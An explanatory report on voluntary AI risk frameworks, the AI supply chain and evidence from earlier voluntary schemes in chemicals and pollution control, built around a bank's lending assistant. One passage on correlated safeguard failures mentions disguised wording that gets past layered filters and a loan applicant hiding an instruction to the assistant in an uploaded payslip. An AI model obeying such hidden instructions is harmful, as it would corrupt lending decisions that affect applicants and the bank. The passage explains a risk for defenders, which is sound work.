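# Voluntary AI risk management frameworks across the supply chain

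## What voluntary frameworks are and whom they are meant to connect

A voluntary AI risk management framework is a published set of practices for finding, assessing and reducing the risks of AI systems. No law requires organisations to follow it. Governments, standards bodies, industry groups and companies all write such frameworks. The best known in the United States is the AI Risk Management Framework (NIST AI RMF), which the National Institute of Standards and Technology published in January 2023. Frameworks use different terms, but the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) finds the same four activities in most of the leading ones: identifying risks, analysing and evaluating them, mitigating them, and governing the process, which mostly means deciding who is responsible for what.

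Few companies that use AI build all of it themselves. The AI supply chain is the set of organisations that supply data, computing power, models, software and services to one another before an AI system reaches its users. A supplier is "upstream" of the organisations that depend on it, and they are "downstream" of it. For *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) searched news articles, press releases and company blogs for ties between such organisations. Starting from 36 large model providers, they found about 9,700 organisations, of which about 4,500 appeared more than twice. The map is incomplete because private deals leave no public trace. When this many organisations jointly produce a system, responsibility for it is split among them. One hope behind voluntary frameworks is that common terms and shared practice will help them coordinate their parts of it.

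### The lending assistant

A bank's loan officers might use an AI assistant that reads loan applications, summarises them and recommends approval or refusal. The bank buys the assistant from a software vendor. The vendor has no language model of its own, so it pays another company for access to a general-purpose model, which can do many tasks and is built into many other companies' products. The bank is a deployer because it uses an AI system in its own work. The model company and the vendor are both developers, because one built the model and the other built the assistant. The distinction between developers and deployers varies from law to law.

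The model company knows what data it trained on, what safety problems came up during development and how the model performed in internal tests. It can retrain the model or replace it with a new version. But it may not know that anyone is using the model to judge loan applicants.

The vendor knows the standing instructions it wrote for the model (the "system prompt"), any lending data it used to train the model further ("fine-tuning"), and how the finished assistant performed in the vendor's tests. It can change all of these and can switch to another model at some cost, but it cannot see the model company's training data.

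Only the bank knows the applicants, how often its officers follow the assistant's recommendations, and who later defaults or complains. The bank can restrict the assistant to writing summaries or stop using it, but cannot repair it.

Now suppose the bank refuses an applicant. Under Regulation B, the US rule on equal credit opportunity, the applicant has a right to the specific principal reasons. The rule's text, in *§ 1002.9 Notifications* from the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), rules out the answer that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score. According to the official commentary, the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, the reasons must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". An examiner who reviews the refusal therefore needs facts from all three companies, even though the bank is the one that answers to the examiner. The bank has to supply its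 reasons and its record of refusals. The vendor has to show how the assistant arrives at a recommendation and how it performed in tests on different groups of applicants. Somebody also has to find out from the model company what weaknesses the model has and when it last changed.

Under the Federal Reserve's *Interagency Guidance on Third-Party Relationships*, a bank that buys a tool must operate safely and lawfully, just as it must when it does the work itself. In April 2026, US bank regulators set out good practice for vendor models in the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*. A bank should understand a vendor model's design, development data and performance, and keep checking its results. The regulators acknowledge that vendors may withhold code, data and methods as proprietary, and say they will not criticise a bank merely for departing from the guidance. The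 guidance also excludes generative AI, so it does not cover the lending assistant. The OCC (2026), one of these regulators, wrote that a request for information on banks' use of generative AI would follow. Much of this gap is therefore left to voluntary documents.

Even with goodwill on all sides, the facts may not reach the bank. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) gives three reasons. Suppliers keep knowledge to themselves, most likely for commercial confidentiality. A supplier may not realise that it has created a risk. A risk may also come from a combination of parts and appear only once the customer uses them. System prompts can create this last problem because each firm in the chain can add a prompt that the others never see (*Position is Power*, 2025). If the lending assistant starts to treat some group of applicants worse, the vendor cannot tell whether the cause is its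 own prompt, the model company's, or the two together.

Explanations also lose accuracy on the way down. Hopkins, Cen and colleagues (2025), in *AI Supply Chains*, studied a line of *d* models in which each firm can probe only its own. An explanation, in their setting, is a set of numbers for how much the output moves when each input moves a little. Each firm estimates these numbers for its own model and combines them with the numbers it received from upstream, using the chain rule of calculus. Every estimate contains some error. If the first firm's explanation has an expected squared error of *E*, the error at the end of the line is at most

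*C*^(*d*−1) × *E* + *K* × (1 + *C* + … + *C*^(*d*−2)),

where *C* and *K* are constants that depend on the models and on how noisy the estimates are. With *C* = 2 and four models in a row, the first term alone is eight times the original error. In simulations, longer and wider chains gave worse explanations, and a person who followed them would have had to change more about themselves to reverse the decision. The simulated models were tiny and the data artificial, so the result is a reason to expect trouble with Regulation B notices and doesn't measure how much.

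Hopkins and colleagues make two other points that are relevant to the bank. An upstream update can break a downstream product even when its maker has changed nothing. The vendor's fine-tuning may also remove a property that the model company built in, such as equal treatment of two groups, so a good test result for the model doesn't show that the assistant would pass the same test.

### Kinds of instrument

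People use "framework" loosely for several kinds of document, which differ in who writes them and who checks.

| Instrument | What it is | Who writes it | Who checks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Framework | Practices that each organisation adapts to its own case | Government agencies, international bodies, industry groups | Usually only the organisation itself |
| Standard | Requirements in wording precise enough for an audit | Committees of a standards body | The organisation, its customers or an outside auditor |
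| Certificate | A statement that an organisation met a standard at the time of an audit | A certification body | The certification body, under the eye of an accreditation body |
| Public commitment | A promise by named companies | The companies, often together with a government | Often nobody in particular; journalists and researchers do some of it |
| Code of practice | Detailed ways of meeting general duties | Experts or industry, often with a public authority | Where a law stands behind the code, the authority that enforces it |

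A management system standard such as ISO/IEC 42001 covers how an organisation sets policy, assigns duties, checks itself and improves. A vendor could be certified and still sell a poor lending assistant, because the auditor certifies the management system, not the product. Signing the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models is voluntary, but the AI Act duties it addresses are mandatory. In a frontier safety framework, a developer sets out how it will assess and limit severe risks from its own most capable models. Sixteen developers promised at a 2024 summit in Seoul to publish one.

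A profile is a version of a framework for one technology, sector or use. In February 2026, the US Treasury published a profile of the NIST AI RMF for financial firms, along with a lexicon of AI terms. According to the Treasury's *Treasury Releases Two New Resources to Guide AI Use*, inconsistent terminology and uneven practices had hindered oversight. A crosswalk is a table that matches the provisions of one framework to those of another. The OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, included something close to a crosswalk in its *Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI* (2026), where each of six steps opens with a list of related provisions in other frameworks.

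A framework that is voluntary in law can still be a commercial requirement. The law firm ZwillGen predicts in *U.S. Treasury Department Publishes AI Guidance for Financial Services* (2026) that the Treasury documents will become a reference in examinations, internal audits and contract negotiations, whether or not a regulator formally adopts them. If a bank writes the profile into its purchasing contract, the vendor has to follow it or lose the customer.

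### Why governments choose voluntary instruments

The usual argument for voluntary frameworks is speed. Bengio and colleagues observe that the best AI systems improve from month to month, while major legislation takes years. An agency can also revise a framework far more easily than a parliament can amend a statute. Some laws, for example, apply to a model only above a certain amount of training computation, but developers have since learned to get better results by using more computation when the model answers, which such a threshold misses. Finally, the bank, the vendor and the model company may be in three different countries, and incompatible national rules can split the market between them. Companies can follow the same voluntary framework even in countries where a given statute has no force.

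The first standard worry about voluntary frameworks is free-riding. A vendor that delays its product for three months of extra tests may lose sales to one that doesn't, and most of the harm from a bad assistant falls on loan applicants, who aren't customers in that transaction. The second is vagueness. A promise to test "appropriately" rules out almost nothing, and a text that many governments must agree on tends to lose its specifics. OECD Watch, a civil society network, welcomed the OECD guidance as a contribution but complained that the final version does not identify the many human and environmental risks of AI. The third is monitoring. Bengio and colleagues reported in early 2026 that nobody ran standardised external audits of frontier safety frameworks.

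Laws can also be vague and unenforced, and the people who write voluntary frameworks can tighten loose wording or pay for audits without a statute. Free-riding looks like the hardest of these problems to solve voluntarily, because better wording and more audits do nothing about companies that never sign.

On a page for businesses, the OECD acknowledges that the surge in frameworks has complicated matters for companies, because jurisdictions define risk management differently. The OECD responded by publishing another framework, along with a guide to the others.

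### What a shared resource would have to do

For the three companies and the regulator to share a framework in any useful sense, it would have to meet three conditions.

The parties need to use terms in the same way. If the vendor says it "tested for bias", the bank should know which groups the vendor compared, on what outcome, and whether it tested the model or the assistant. There is no reason to expect shared terms to develop on their own. Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues (2025) argue in *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* that AI supply chains grew out of many separate transactions, with little shared planning and no priority on shared language.

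The framework would also have to lead them to similar practices. If two vendors agreed on what "monitoring" means but one did it daily and the other yearly, the bank would learn little from hearing that both monitor.

The hardest condition to meet is that each party passes usable information to the next. Sheh and Geappen (2025), in *Identifying the Supply Chain of AI for Trustworthiness and Risk Management*, compare AI with packaged food. A food manufacturer records the batch number of every ingredient, so if one batch is contaminated, the manufacturer can recall the right products and the supplier can warn its other customers. They find no equally established system for AI, where end users bear most of the risk and have the least information. They also describe the NIST AI RMF as mainly a tool for one organisation managing one system, whereas the OECD guidance addresses everyone from suppliers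 of finance, hardware and data to the companies that deploy AI.

People disagree about how far up the chain the bank should have to look. In an industry position, CBA (2026) proposes that banks assess their direct vendors and make sure that expectations pass down to the suppliers behind them, without supervising every supplier. It also favours standards and certification to streamline vendor checks. This is sensible on cost, because a bank with hundreds of vendors cannot investigate each one's suppliers. But it works only if the certificate includes the facts the bank needs, and a certificate for a management system includes little about why the assistant refused an applicant.

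### Four levels of evidence

Claims that a framework "works" can mean quite different things, and it helps to sort the evidence by level:

- **Adoption.** The vendor announces that it follows the framework.
- **Published documents.** It releases a risk policy, a test report or a description of the model.
- **Changed practice.** It does something that it would not otherwise have done, such as rerunning its bias tests whenever the model company issues an update, and holding back a release that fails.
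- **Reduced harm.** Fewer applicants get a wrongful refusal or a false reason for one.

A press release is enough to establish adoption, and anyone can read the documents. To learn about practice, an outsider needs internal records, interviews or an audit. To learn about harm, they need outcome data and something to compare it with. There tends to be more evidence about adoption and documents because it is easier to get.

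Reaching one level does not guarantee reaching the next. Symbolic adoption means taking on a framework's documents and language without changing decisions or practice. The vendor might appoint a head of AI risk and publish a policy in the framework's vocabulary, but still ship every update on the old schedule. Its documents would look the same as those of a vendor that had changed its practices. Real changes in practice can also fail if the vendor's tests measure the wrong thing. Bengio and colleagues warn that test results from before release do not reliably predict how a system behaves in use.

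Comparing companies that adopted a framework with companies that did not can be a very misleading way to judge whether it reduces harm. In a hypothetical market, 200 vendors of lending assistants each handle the same number of applications. Half have a dedicated testing team and make 2 serious errors per 1,000 decisions, while the other half have no such team and make 6. A framework then appears that has no effect on errors. Vendors with a testing team find it easy to adopt, and 80 of those 100 do, compared with 20 of the 100 without a team.

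| | With a testing team (2 errors per 1,000) | Without one (6 errors per 1,000) | Average errors per 1,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Adopters | 80 vendors | 20 vendors | 2.8 |
| Non-adopters | 20 vendors | 80 vendors | 5.2 |

Adopters make 46% fewer errors, but the framework causes none of this difference. It is a selection effect, meaning that the difference between adopters and others existed before adoption. The gap disappears when researchers compare only vendors that have a testing team, but they need to know which vendors have one, and outsiders often can't observe good management.

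Comparing the same vendors before and after adoption removes fixed differences of this kind, but any change may have other causes. Suppose the model company releases a better model in the same year, and every vendor's rate falls by 0.5. Adopters go from 2.8 to 2.3, and non-adopters from 5.2 to 4.7. Comparing the two changes correctly shows that the framework had no effect, but this method assumes that both groups would have changed by the same amount without the framework. That assumption may be wrong, because a vendor that adopts a framework just after a scandal was probably going to improve anyway.

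## Risk principles taken from other industries

Most of the ideas in AI risk frameworks are older than the AI systems they now cover. Risk managers already had a general process, auditors had a way of dividing duties, banks had guidance on testing models, and aviation and nuclear engineers wrote safety cases. Some AI frameworks cite the older source, which documents the borrowing. Similarity alone is weak evidence of borrowing, because anyone managing a risk will probably end up identifying it, judging how serious it is, and dealing with it.

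### ISO 31000 and the general risk process

ISO 31000 is a 16-page document from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) with guidelines for managing any kind of risk in any organisation. The current edition is *Risk management* (2018), and a committee is drafting its replacement. ISO offers the guidelines only as guidance, so organisations cannot get a certificate for following them. The guidelines define risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives", and the effect can be good or bad.

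*The Orange Book Management of Risk* explains much the same steps for UK government departments, which must follow the main principles or explain publicly why they did not. The bank with the lending assistant could apply these steps to the risk that a refused applicant receives a reason that isn't the real one.

The bank starts with context. It limits the exercise to the assistant as its officers use it for consumer loans, and decides in advance how it will judge the result. Suppose it settles on a trigger: if more than 5 in 1,000 refusal letters give a reason that the file doesn't support, something has to change. (The trigger doesn't make the first five letters lawful.)

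Identification means listing how the false reasons could arise. The assistant might misread a payslip, or produce a plausible reason that had no part in its recommendation. An officer might copy that reason without checking it. The company that supplies the model might update it. The UK government tells departments to include risks whose sources they don't control, which would cover such an update.

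In the analysis step, the bank estimates likelihood and consequences. Its staff compare 400 past refusal letters with the files and find that 8 of them, or 2%, give reasons the files don't support. At 6,000 refusals a year, that would be about 120 letters. Some of those applicants will fix the wrong thing and apply again, and some may sue.

Evaluation compares this estimate with the trigger. The estimate of 20 per 1,000 is well above the trigger of 5. Sampling error doesn't change that conclusion, since 8 in 400 is compatible with a true rate of roughly 9 to 39 per 1,000, and even the low end of that range is above the trigger.

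The bank then has to choose how to treat the risk. It could avoid the risk by no longer asking the assistant for recommendations, or knowingly accept it. It could make false reasons less likely by having officers write them from the file, or reduce the damage by giving applicants a quick way to challenge a refusal. It could also share the risk through a contract that makes the vendor pay for errors, but the bank would keep its duty to the applicant.

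Monitoring means repeating the sample, perhaps every quarter and after every model update the bank hears about. Communication happens during every other step. The bank needs to tell the officers why their work has changed and tell the vendor what it found. It also needs someone upstream to tell it about updates, or it will sample at the wrong times.

The best-documented adaptation of this process to AI is ISO/IEC 23894, a 2023 standard with guidance on AI risk management. According to a NIST crosswalk (2025), it follows the structure of ISO 31000, with additions for AI where needed. For example, ISO 31000 has a single clause on identifying risks, which the AI standard divides into assets, risk sources, events, controls and consequences.

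The same crosswalk matches these clauses to the four functions of the NIST AI RMF (govern, map, measure and manage), but lists no match for the clause on communication and consultation. It does match a separate clause on setting up communication, so the gap may partly reflect how the two texts were read. The gap is still awkward, because facts pass from one company to the next through communication.

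In the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of the EU code of practice, signatories promise to identify risks, analyse them, and decide whether they are acceptable. If the risks aren't acceptable, signatories must add safeguards and start again. These steps follow the same order as ISO 31000, but the measure that sets them out doesn't cite the standard.

### The three lines model

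The people who run a risk process can have conflicting interests. The bank's head of consumer lending is the natural owner of the false-reasons risk, but probably also has targets for loan volume. The three lines model, whose best-known publisher is the Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), divides duties with this kind of conflict in mind. The IIA (2020) reworked an older scheme called the "three lines of defense", and according to The IIA's *Statements of Position*, a new statement replaced that paper in July 2026. Mims (2026) notes in *The IIA Updates Its Statement of Position on the Three Lines Model* that the core structure is the same.

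In the Three Lines Model of the Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), people in first-line roles deliver the product and own its risks. Those in second-line roles supply expertise, monitor the risks and challenge the owners. Internal audit, the third line, checks the work of both and answers to the board. Because the lines are roles, one team can hold both first-line and second-line ones. Second-line staff are part of management and never fully independent of it. Auditors must be independent of management, so the board hires and fires their head, they can see any records they need, and they don't give assurance on activities they recently ran.

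At the bank, the head of lending would decide that officers write the reasons themselves. A model risk team would draw the sample of 400 letters, and internal auditors would check that the team drew it fairly and that someone acted on the result. A vendor with 20 employees may have no internal auditor, and its testers may report to the person who wants to ship the product.

The three lines model also covers only one organisation at a time. The bank's auditors can open any file in the bank, but they have no right to do so at the vendor or the model company unless a contract grants it. The three lines could work well in all three companies while nobody checked what passes between them.

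The closest match to the three lines model in an AI framework is Measure 8.1 of the EU code, under which developers assign responsibility for risk oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. These four roles correspond to the board and the three lines. The summary of the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) credits best practice in other safety-critical industries but doesn't name the three lines model, so the link to that model rests on a strong resemblance.

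### Bank guidance on model risk

US banks relied on statistical models long before language models existed, and in April 2011 the Federal Reserve and the OCC issued guidance on managing the risks of those models (SR 11-7). In April 2026, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 26-2) replaced it. The new guidance also sets out good practice for vendor models, and the regulators expect it to be mainly relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

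A "model" in this guidance is a complex method that turns input data into quantitative estimates. How closely a bank should examine a model depends on how much business relies on its output and what the bank uses it for. To validate a model, reviewers check whether its design makes sense, compare its outputs with what later happened, and keep monitoring it as conditions change. For example, if a credit model gives each of 1,000 borrowers a 3% chance of default, about 30 of them should default. If 60 do, the model needs work.

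This check is much weaker for the harm in the lending example. The bank learns whether approved borrowers repay, but it never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid. Wrongful refusals can therefore stay hidden even if the bank compares its predictions with outcomes every month.

The Federal Reserve's guidance also calls for "effective challenge", which means that a model's critics need expertise, enough independence to be objective, and enough standing in the organisation to get things changed. It also recommends assessing models in aggregate, because several can fail together if they share data or assumptions. That advice would suit a bank whose lending assistant, fraud alerts and customer chatbot all run on the same general-purpose model.

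However, SR 26-2 excludes generative and agentic AI but covers other kinds of AI. A footnote refers banks to their existing risk management for any tool outside the guidance. If the lending assistant combined a conventional credit score with a language model, the guidance would cover the score and leave the language model to the bank's judgement. The definition would fit the language model badly even without the exclusion, since a written summary of a loan application isn't a quantitative estimate.

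NIST's Playbook, a collection of suggestions that accompanies the NIST AI RMF, recommends effective challenge by name and lists SR 11-7 among its references. The same passage describes the three lines approach but notes that it may be impractical for small organisations, which could build a culture of effective challenge instead. AI developers may therefore still be applying a banking idea from 2011 to systems that bank regulators have set aside for now.

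### Safety cases

Engineers write a safety case to show, with evidence for each claim, why a system is safe enough for a given use. The burden of proof lies with whoever wants to operate the system. In Britain, for example, a nuclear operator must produce a safety case, and the regulator can examine it and withhold permission.

For the lending assistant, the main claim might be that refused applicants get true reasons. The bank could support it with three narrower claims: officers write the reasons from the file, they don't simply copy the assistant's summary, and the bank retests after every model update. Its written procedures could be evidence for the first, and a sample of letters for the second. The third would fail if nobody upstream had agreed to announce updates. The main advantage of this format is that it makes missing evidence easy to see, whereas a list of completed tests could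 hide the gap.

*International AI Safety Report Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) traces AI safety cases to aviation and nuclear engineering. Several leading developers now refer to safety cases in their frontier safety frameworks. Under Google DeepMind's 2025 framework, for instance, general release of a model that has reached a critical capability level depends on an internal review of its safety case. The report adds that adoption is limited and that researchers disagree about whether the method suits general-purpose AI.

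Safety cases have also failed in the industries that developed them. In 2006 a British military Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. Engineers and officials had finished a safety case for the aircraft the year before. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official inquiry, concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that the safety case had become a paperwork exercise, partly because the people involved assumed the aircraft was safe anyway. This was an example of symbolic adoption, and it happened in a field with far better data than AI developers have.

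### The UK's five principles

These procedures give little guidance on what a good result would be. The UK government addressed that more directly in its March 2023 white paper, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, which set out five principles for every sector: safety, security and robustness; appropriate transparency and explainability; fairness; accountability and governance; and contestability and redress. The white paper builds openly on the OECD's AI principles. Ministers decided not to create a new AI regulator or, at first, to put the principles into statute. Existing regulators would apply them in their own fields.

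If the lending bank were British, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) would look at how it treats customers, the Information Commissioner's Office at its use of personal data, and the Equality and Human Rights Commission at discrimination. An advantage of this arrangement is that the FCA already knows how lending works. But each regulator sees only part of the case, and the company that makes the model may not be a financial firm.

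At the start of 2026, Parliament still had not put the five principles into law, and financial regulators were relying on their existing rules. The House of Commons Treasury Committee criticised this as a wait-and-see approach in *Artificial intelligence in financial services* (January 2026). It asked the FCA to publish guidance by the end of 2026 on how consumer protection rules apply to AI. This suggests that general principles and capable regulators had not given firms clear enough guidance.

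### What general-purpose models lack

Other industries developed their risk methods for products with known failure rates, a fixed design and a clear boundary. General-purpose AI models often have none of these.

US guidance for airliners treats a catastrophic failure as acceptable only if engineers expect it no more than about once in a billion flight hours. Nobody can test an aircraft for that long, so engineers calculate the rate from the failure rates of its parts. A language model has no parts with known failure rates, so testers have to measure its failure rate directly. If they run *n* cases and see no failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95% confidence. So 3,000 test applications without a failure only show that the lending assistant fails less than about once in 1,000. Showing a rate below one in a million would take 3 million cases without a failure.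 Even then, the result would hold only for that version of the model and for applicants like those in the test.

Engineers in older industries can often treat failures as independent, which is also harder to do with AI. Suppose a model's own refusals, a filter on its inputs and a filter on its outputs each miss one attack in ten. If the misses are independent, one attack in 1,000 gets through all three. If the same disguised wording fools all three, one in ten gets through, and attackers look for such wording. Bengio and colleagues reported in late 2025 that sophisticated attackers could still get past safeguards about half the time when they had ten attempts. A loan applicant could try something similar by hiding an instruction to the assistant in an uploaded payslip.

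The design is also unstable, because a model company can change its model while thousands of products depend on it. A deeper difficulty is that the company behind a general-purpose model can't state the model's purpose in any detail, because customers are meant to find uses for it. The Federal Reserve wants model development to begin with a clear statement of purpose and warns that use beyond that purpose adds risk.

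The boundary of the system is also unclear. The EU code covers models, but its signatories recognise that they should consider the software around a model as far as they can reasonably foresee it. For the lending assistant, that might include the vendor's system prompt, which the model company never sees.

These problems are much less severe for the bank than for the model company. The bank uses its model for one purpose, makes thousands of decisions a year and has files to check them against, so it can produce failure statistics for common errors, though not for wrongful refusals. These statistics are missing mainly for rare and severe harms, and upstream, where nobody knows all of a model's uses. The older methods should therefore transfer better to deployers than to developers of general-purpose models.

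### Process without numbers

Defenders of the borrowed principles can reply that most of them never depended on precise numbers. ISO's definition of likelihood explicitly covers subjective and qualitative judgements. The UK government also accepts qualitative analysis if analysts consider the limits of their evidence. The signatories of the EU code invoke the precautionary principle for risks where scientific data don't yet allow a complete assessment. When a bank needs a model before validation is complete, the Federal Reserve suggests limiting the model's use or monitoring it more closely. Even without a failure rate, a company that names an owner for a risk, writes down in advance what would make it stop, and lets someone independent review the result is better placed than one that does nothing.

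This reply seems right about the parts of the process that concern duties, records and triggers, but it doesn't settle evaluation, where somebody has to decide how much risk is acceptable. Bengio and colleagues find no clear methods for setting that level for frontier models, or for linking a model's capabilities to it. The UK government says of risk in general that an organisation cannot compare risks or add them up without a standard for comparison. If the model company calls a failure "unlikely" and means one in a million, while the vendor means one in fifty, the bank can receive a well-prepared risk register from each and still not know how much risk it is taking on.

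The frameworks also differ in whose risk they manage. ISO 31000 defines risk by its effect on objectives, and each organisation has its own. A bank could therefore follow every step of the standard and still rank wrongly refusing an applicant below a late software delivery, unless the law or its own policy makes fair treatment one of its objectives. The Federal Reserve defines model risk as the potential for adverse *financial* consequences, so a wrongful refusal counts only if it costs someone money, for instance through a lawsuit. The EU code instead uses the AI Act's definition of risk, which concerns the probability and severity of harm.

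## What earlier voluntary schemes changed in chemicals, pollution control and cybersecurity

Symbolic adoption is hard to detect unless researchers can measure the same outcome at companies that joined a scheme and at companies that didn't. Pollution is one of the few such outcomes, because US factories that handle large amounts of toxic chemicals have had to report their emissions to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) every year since 1987. Most of the good evidence on voluntary schemes outside AI therefore concerns emissions, accidents and breaches of environmental law.

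### Responsible Care

In 1984, a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The US public blamed the whole chemical industry, and the share with a favourable opinion of it fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. The industry's main trade association, now called the American Chemistry Council, launched Responsible Care in 1989 and made it a condition of membership. Members accepted ten principles and six codes with more than 100 management practices for pollution prevention, process safety, emergency response and other areas.

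The codes specified what companies had to organise, but not the results they had to achieve. King and Lenox point out in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* that a company could meet the requirement to keep reducing waste either by redesigning a production process or by using less paper in its offices. Each member assessed its own progress and sent the association a report signed by its chief executive. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association had never expelled a member for falling short.

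King and Lenox published the first large test of the scheme in 2000. They followed 3,606 chemical facilities, owned by about 1,500 firms, from 1987 to 1996. By the end, 160 of the firms were members, and members owned about a third of the facilities. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and predicted every facility's emissions from its size and line of business. A facility's score was the gap between its actual and predicted emissions, and they counted a firm as improving if its average score fell from one year to the next.

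The firms that joined were larger and better known than non-members, and dirtier than others of their size and type. After 1990 they also improved more slowly than non-members, by 0.045 points a year on a scale where yearly changes had a standard deviation of about 0.4. This small gap was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox used fixed effects, which remove all constant differences between firms. But this test was weak because few firms joined or left after 1990.

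King and Lenox also compared the years before and after the launch. Non-members' yearly cuts in emissions sped up by about 11 percentage points, and members' by about 2. This gap remained after they added fixed effects. They suggest that the scheme may have drawn outside attention to the firms that had not joined. If so, non-members are a poor comparison group, because the scheme helped to cut their emissions too, and the comparison counts that benefit against it.

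Selection effects remain the main worry, because companies may have joined when they expected trouble in cutting pollution. In *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) tried to address this using data on 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 firms between 1988 and 2001. They used instrumental variables, which are factors that affect a company's chance of joining but don't otherwise affect its pollution.

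*Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, an earlier working paper by Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, illustrates the idea with Dow Chemical. If regulators or neighbours put pressure on Dow over a plant in New Jersey, Dow has more reason to join Responsible Care. Its plant in Louisiana then enters the scheme too, although nobody put pressure on that plant. If plants like the one in Louisiana then change their emissions, the scheme is the likely cause. The argument fails if cleaner technology spreads from one Dow plant to another, but that would normally make the scheme look better than it was. This method doesn't work for companies with a single plant, so for the full sample the two economists used facts such as whether a firm had belonged to the trade association before Responsible Care existed. That is less convincing, since old members may have differed from other firms in many ways.

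They found that plants in the scheme emitted 15.9% more toxicity-weighted pollution than comparable plants outside it. Emissions across the sample were falling by about 4% a year, so the difference equals roughly four years of progress. The exact figure should be treated with some caution, because in the working paper, which used a smaller sample and measured pollution per employee, the average effect was between a 2% reduction and a 12% increase. Neither version is consistent with a large reduction.

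The same two economists reached a very different result for accidents in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013). They studied 2,963 plants over the same years and estimated that Responsible Care prevented 2.99 accidents per 100 plants a year, a fall of 69.3%. A second method, which matched member plants with non-members that looked about equally likely to join, gave an estimate of only 0.66 accidents per 100 plants. The larger estimate depends on the instrument being valid, and matching can't correct for differences that the data don't record. The size of the effect is very uncertain, but both methods point to fewer accidents.

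One plausible reason the scheme reduced accidents but not pollution is that accidents harm the company itself, while routine emissions mostly harm other people. An explosion destroys the company's equipment, stops production and injures its staff, so a manager who learns a better safety practice at an association meeting has good reason to use it.

### What outside certification added

In 2002, Lenox presented follow-up research on the scheme. According to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), the industry replied that its critics were studying old codes, which it had since replaced with a modernised management system and a mandatory security programme with third-party verification. From 2005, members also had to let outside auditors certify their management systems.

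This change tested the standard explanation for the scheme's poor results, which was weak checking. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, compared emissions at 821 plants between 1996 and 2010, before and after certification became mandatory, using non-member plants as the comparison group, and found no statistically discernible effect. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, made the same comparison for the likelihood and severity of accidents at 1,136 facilities and also found no significant change.

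Accidents are rare, so Li and her colleagues could have missed a modest improvement. Both studies also measure only what certification added to an existing scheme. Still, they count against the idea that audits can repair a weak scheme. The auditors certified management systems, and a company with a sound system can still set itself easy targets.

### ISO 14001 and the club theory

The most favourable evidence comes from ISO 14001, the environmental management standard that ISO published in 1996. To get a certificate, a facility must review its environmental practices, write and carry out a plan, assign responsibilities and have a way to correct problems. It can declare its own conformity, but ISO encourages outside audits. Any facility may apply, including one with a long record of violations. ISO 14001 is the same kind of standard as ISO/IEC 42001, so research on it is probably the nearest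 thing to evidence about certified AI management systems.

In *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance*, Potoski and Prakash use the economist James Buchanan's 1965 theory of clubs to explain why a company would take on a voluntary scheme's requirements. A swimming club gives its members a pool that they can share and outsiders can't use. In a voluntary scheme, the shared good is the scheme's reputation. Customers, neighbours and inspectors can't see most of what happens inside a factory, but they can see its certificate, and they give the company some credit for it. One certified plant that Potoski and Prakash contacted flew an ISO 14001 flag. Companies earn this credit by meeting the scheme's requirements, and in a successful scheme, meeting them also produces a public benefit such as cleaner air.

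The weakness of a shared reputation is that a member can use it without contributing to it. Imagine that membership is worth $100,000 a year to each company, that meeting the requirements costs $60,000, and that going through the motions costs $10,000. A company that shirks saves $50,000. If the scheme's managers catch a shirking member with probability *p* and expel it, the company loses its reputational benefit *R*, plus any fine *F*. Honest membership pays only if

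*p* × (*R* + *F*) ≥ the money saved by shirking.

The managers would have to catch half of all shirkers if there were no fine, but only one in ten if the fine were $400,000. If they catch nobody, every member does better by shirking. Outsiders eventually notice, the certificate loses its value, and honest members have spent $60,000 for nothing. Monitoring and sanctions can therefore partly replace each other, but a scheme that lacks either depends entirely on goodwill.

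King and Lenox describe two ways a voluntary scheme can go wrong. Poor performers may join to hide among better ones, which economists call adverse selection. Members may also adopt the standard in form but skip the effort, a moral hazard that leads to symbolic adoption. In both cases, the scheme makes it harder for outsiders to tell good companies from bad ones. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, adds that the whole industry suffers when self-regulation fails, so each company can leave the work to others.

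Potoski and Prakash tested whether ISO 14001 avoids these problems by studying 3,709 US facilities that counted as major sources of air pollution. By December 2001, 151 of them were certified. The study measured the share of months in 2000 and 2001 in which regulators listed a facility as out of compliance with air pollution rules. Potoski and Prakash first modelled which facilities sought certification, then estimated the effect of certification, adjusting for that choice. They also controlled for each facility's inspections, penalties and compliance record in 1995 and 1996, before the standard existed.

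They concluded that certification reduced the time facilities spent out of compliance by about 7 percentage points, or about 25 days a year. The raw difference was only about four days a year, with certified facilities out of compliance 11.4% of the time and the others 12.5%. Both figures can be right only if the certified facilities would otherwise have been out of compliance around 19% of the time, much more than average. Some evidence supports this, since facilities with middling records and frequent inspections were more likely to seek a certificate. But most of the estimated effect comes from the model's correction for selection, so the 25-day estimate depends on that correction being right.

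One assumption behind the correction is that a facility's emissions affect its compliance only by making it more or less likely to seek certification. Potoski and Prakash defend this assumption by arguing that the rules mostly specify equipment and procedures, not amounts of pollution. They report that the result doesn't depend on this assumption, and that several other statistical models gave similar answers. They also acknowledge that they don't know which other voluntary schemes the facilities had joined, so some of the effect attributed to ISO 14001 may be due to those schemes.

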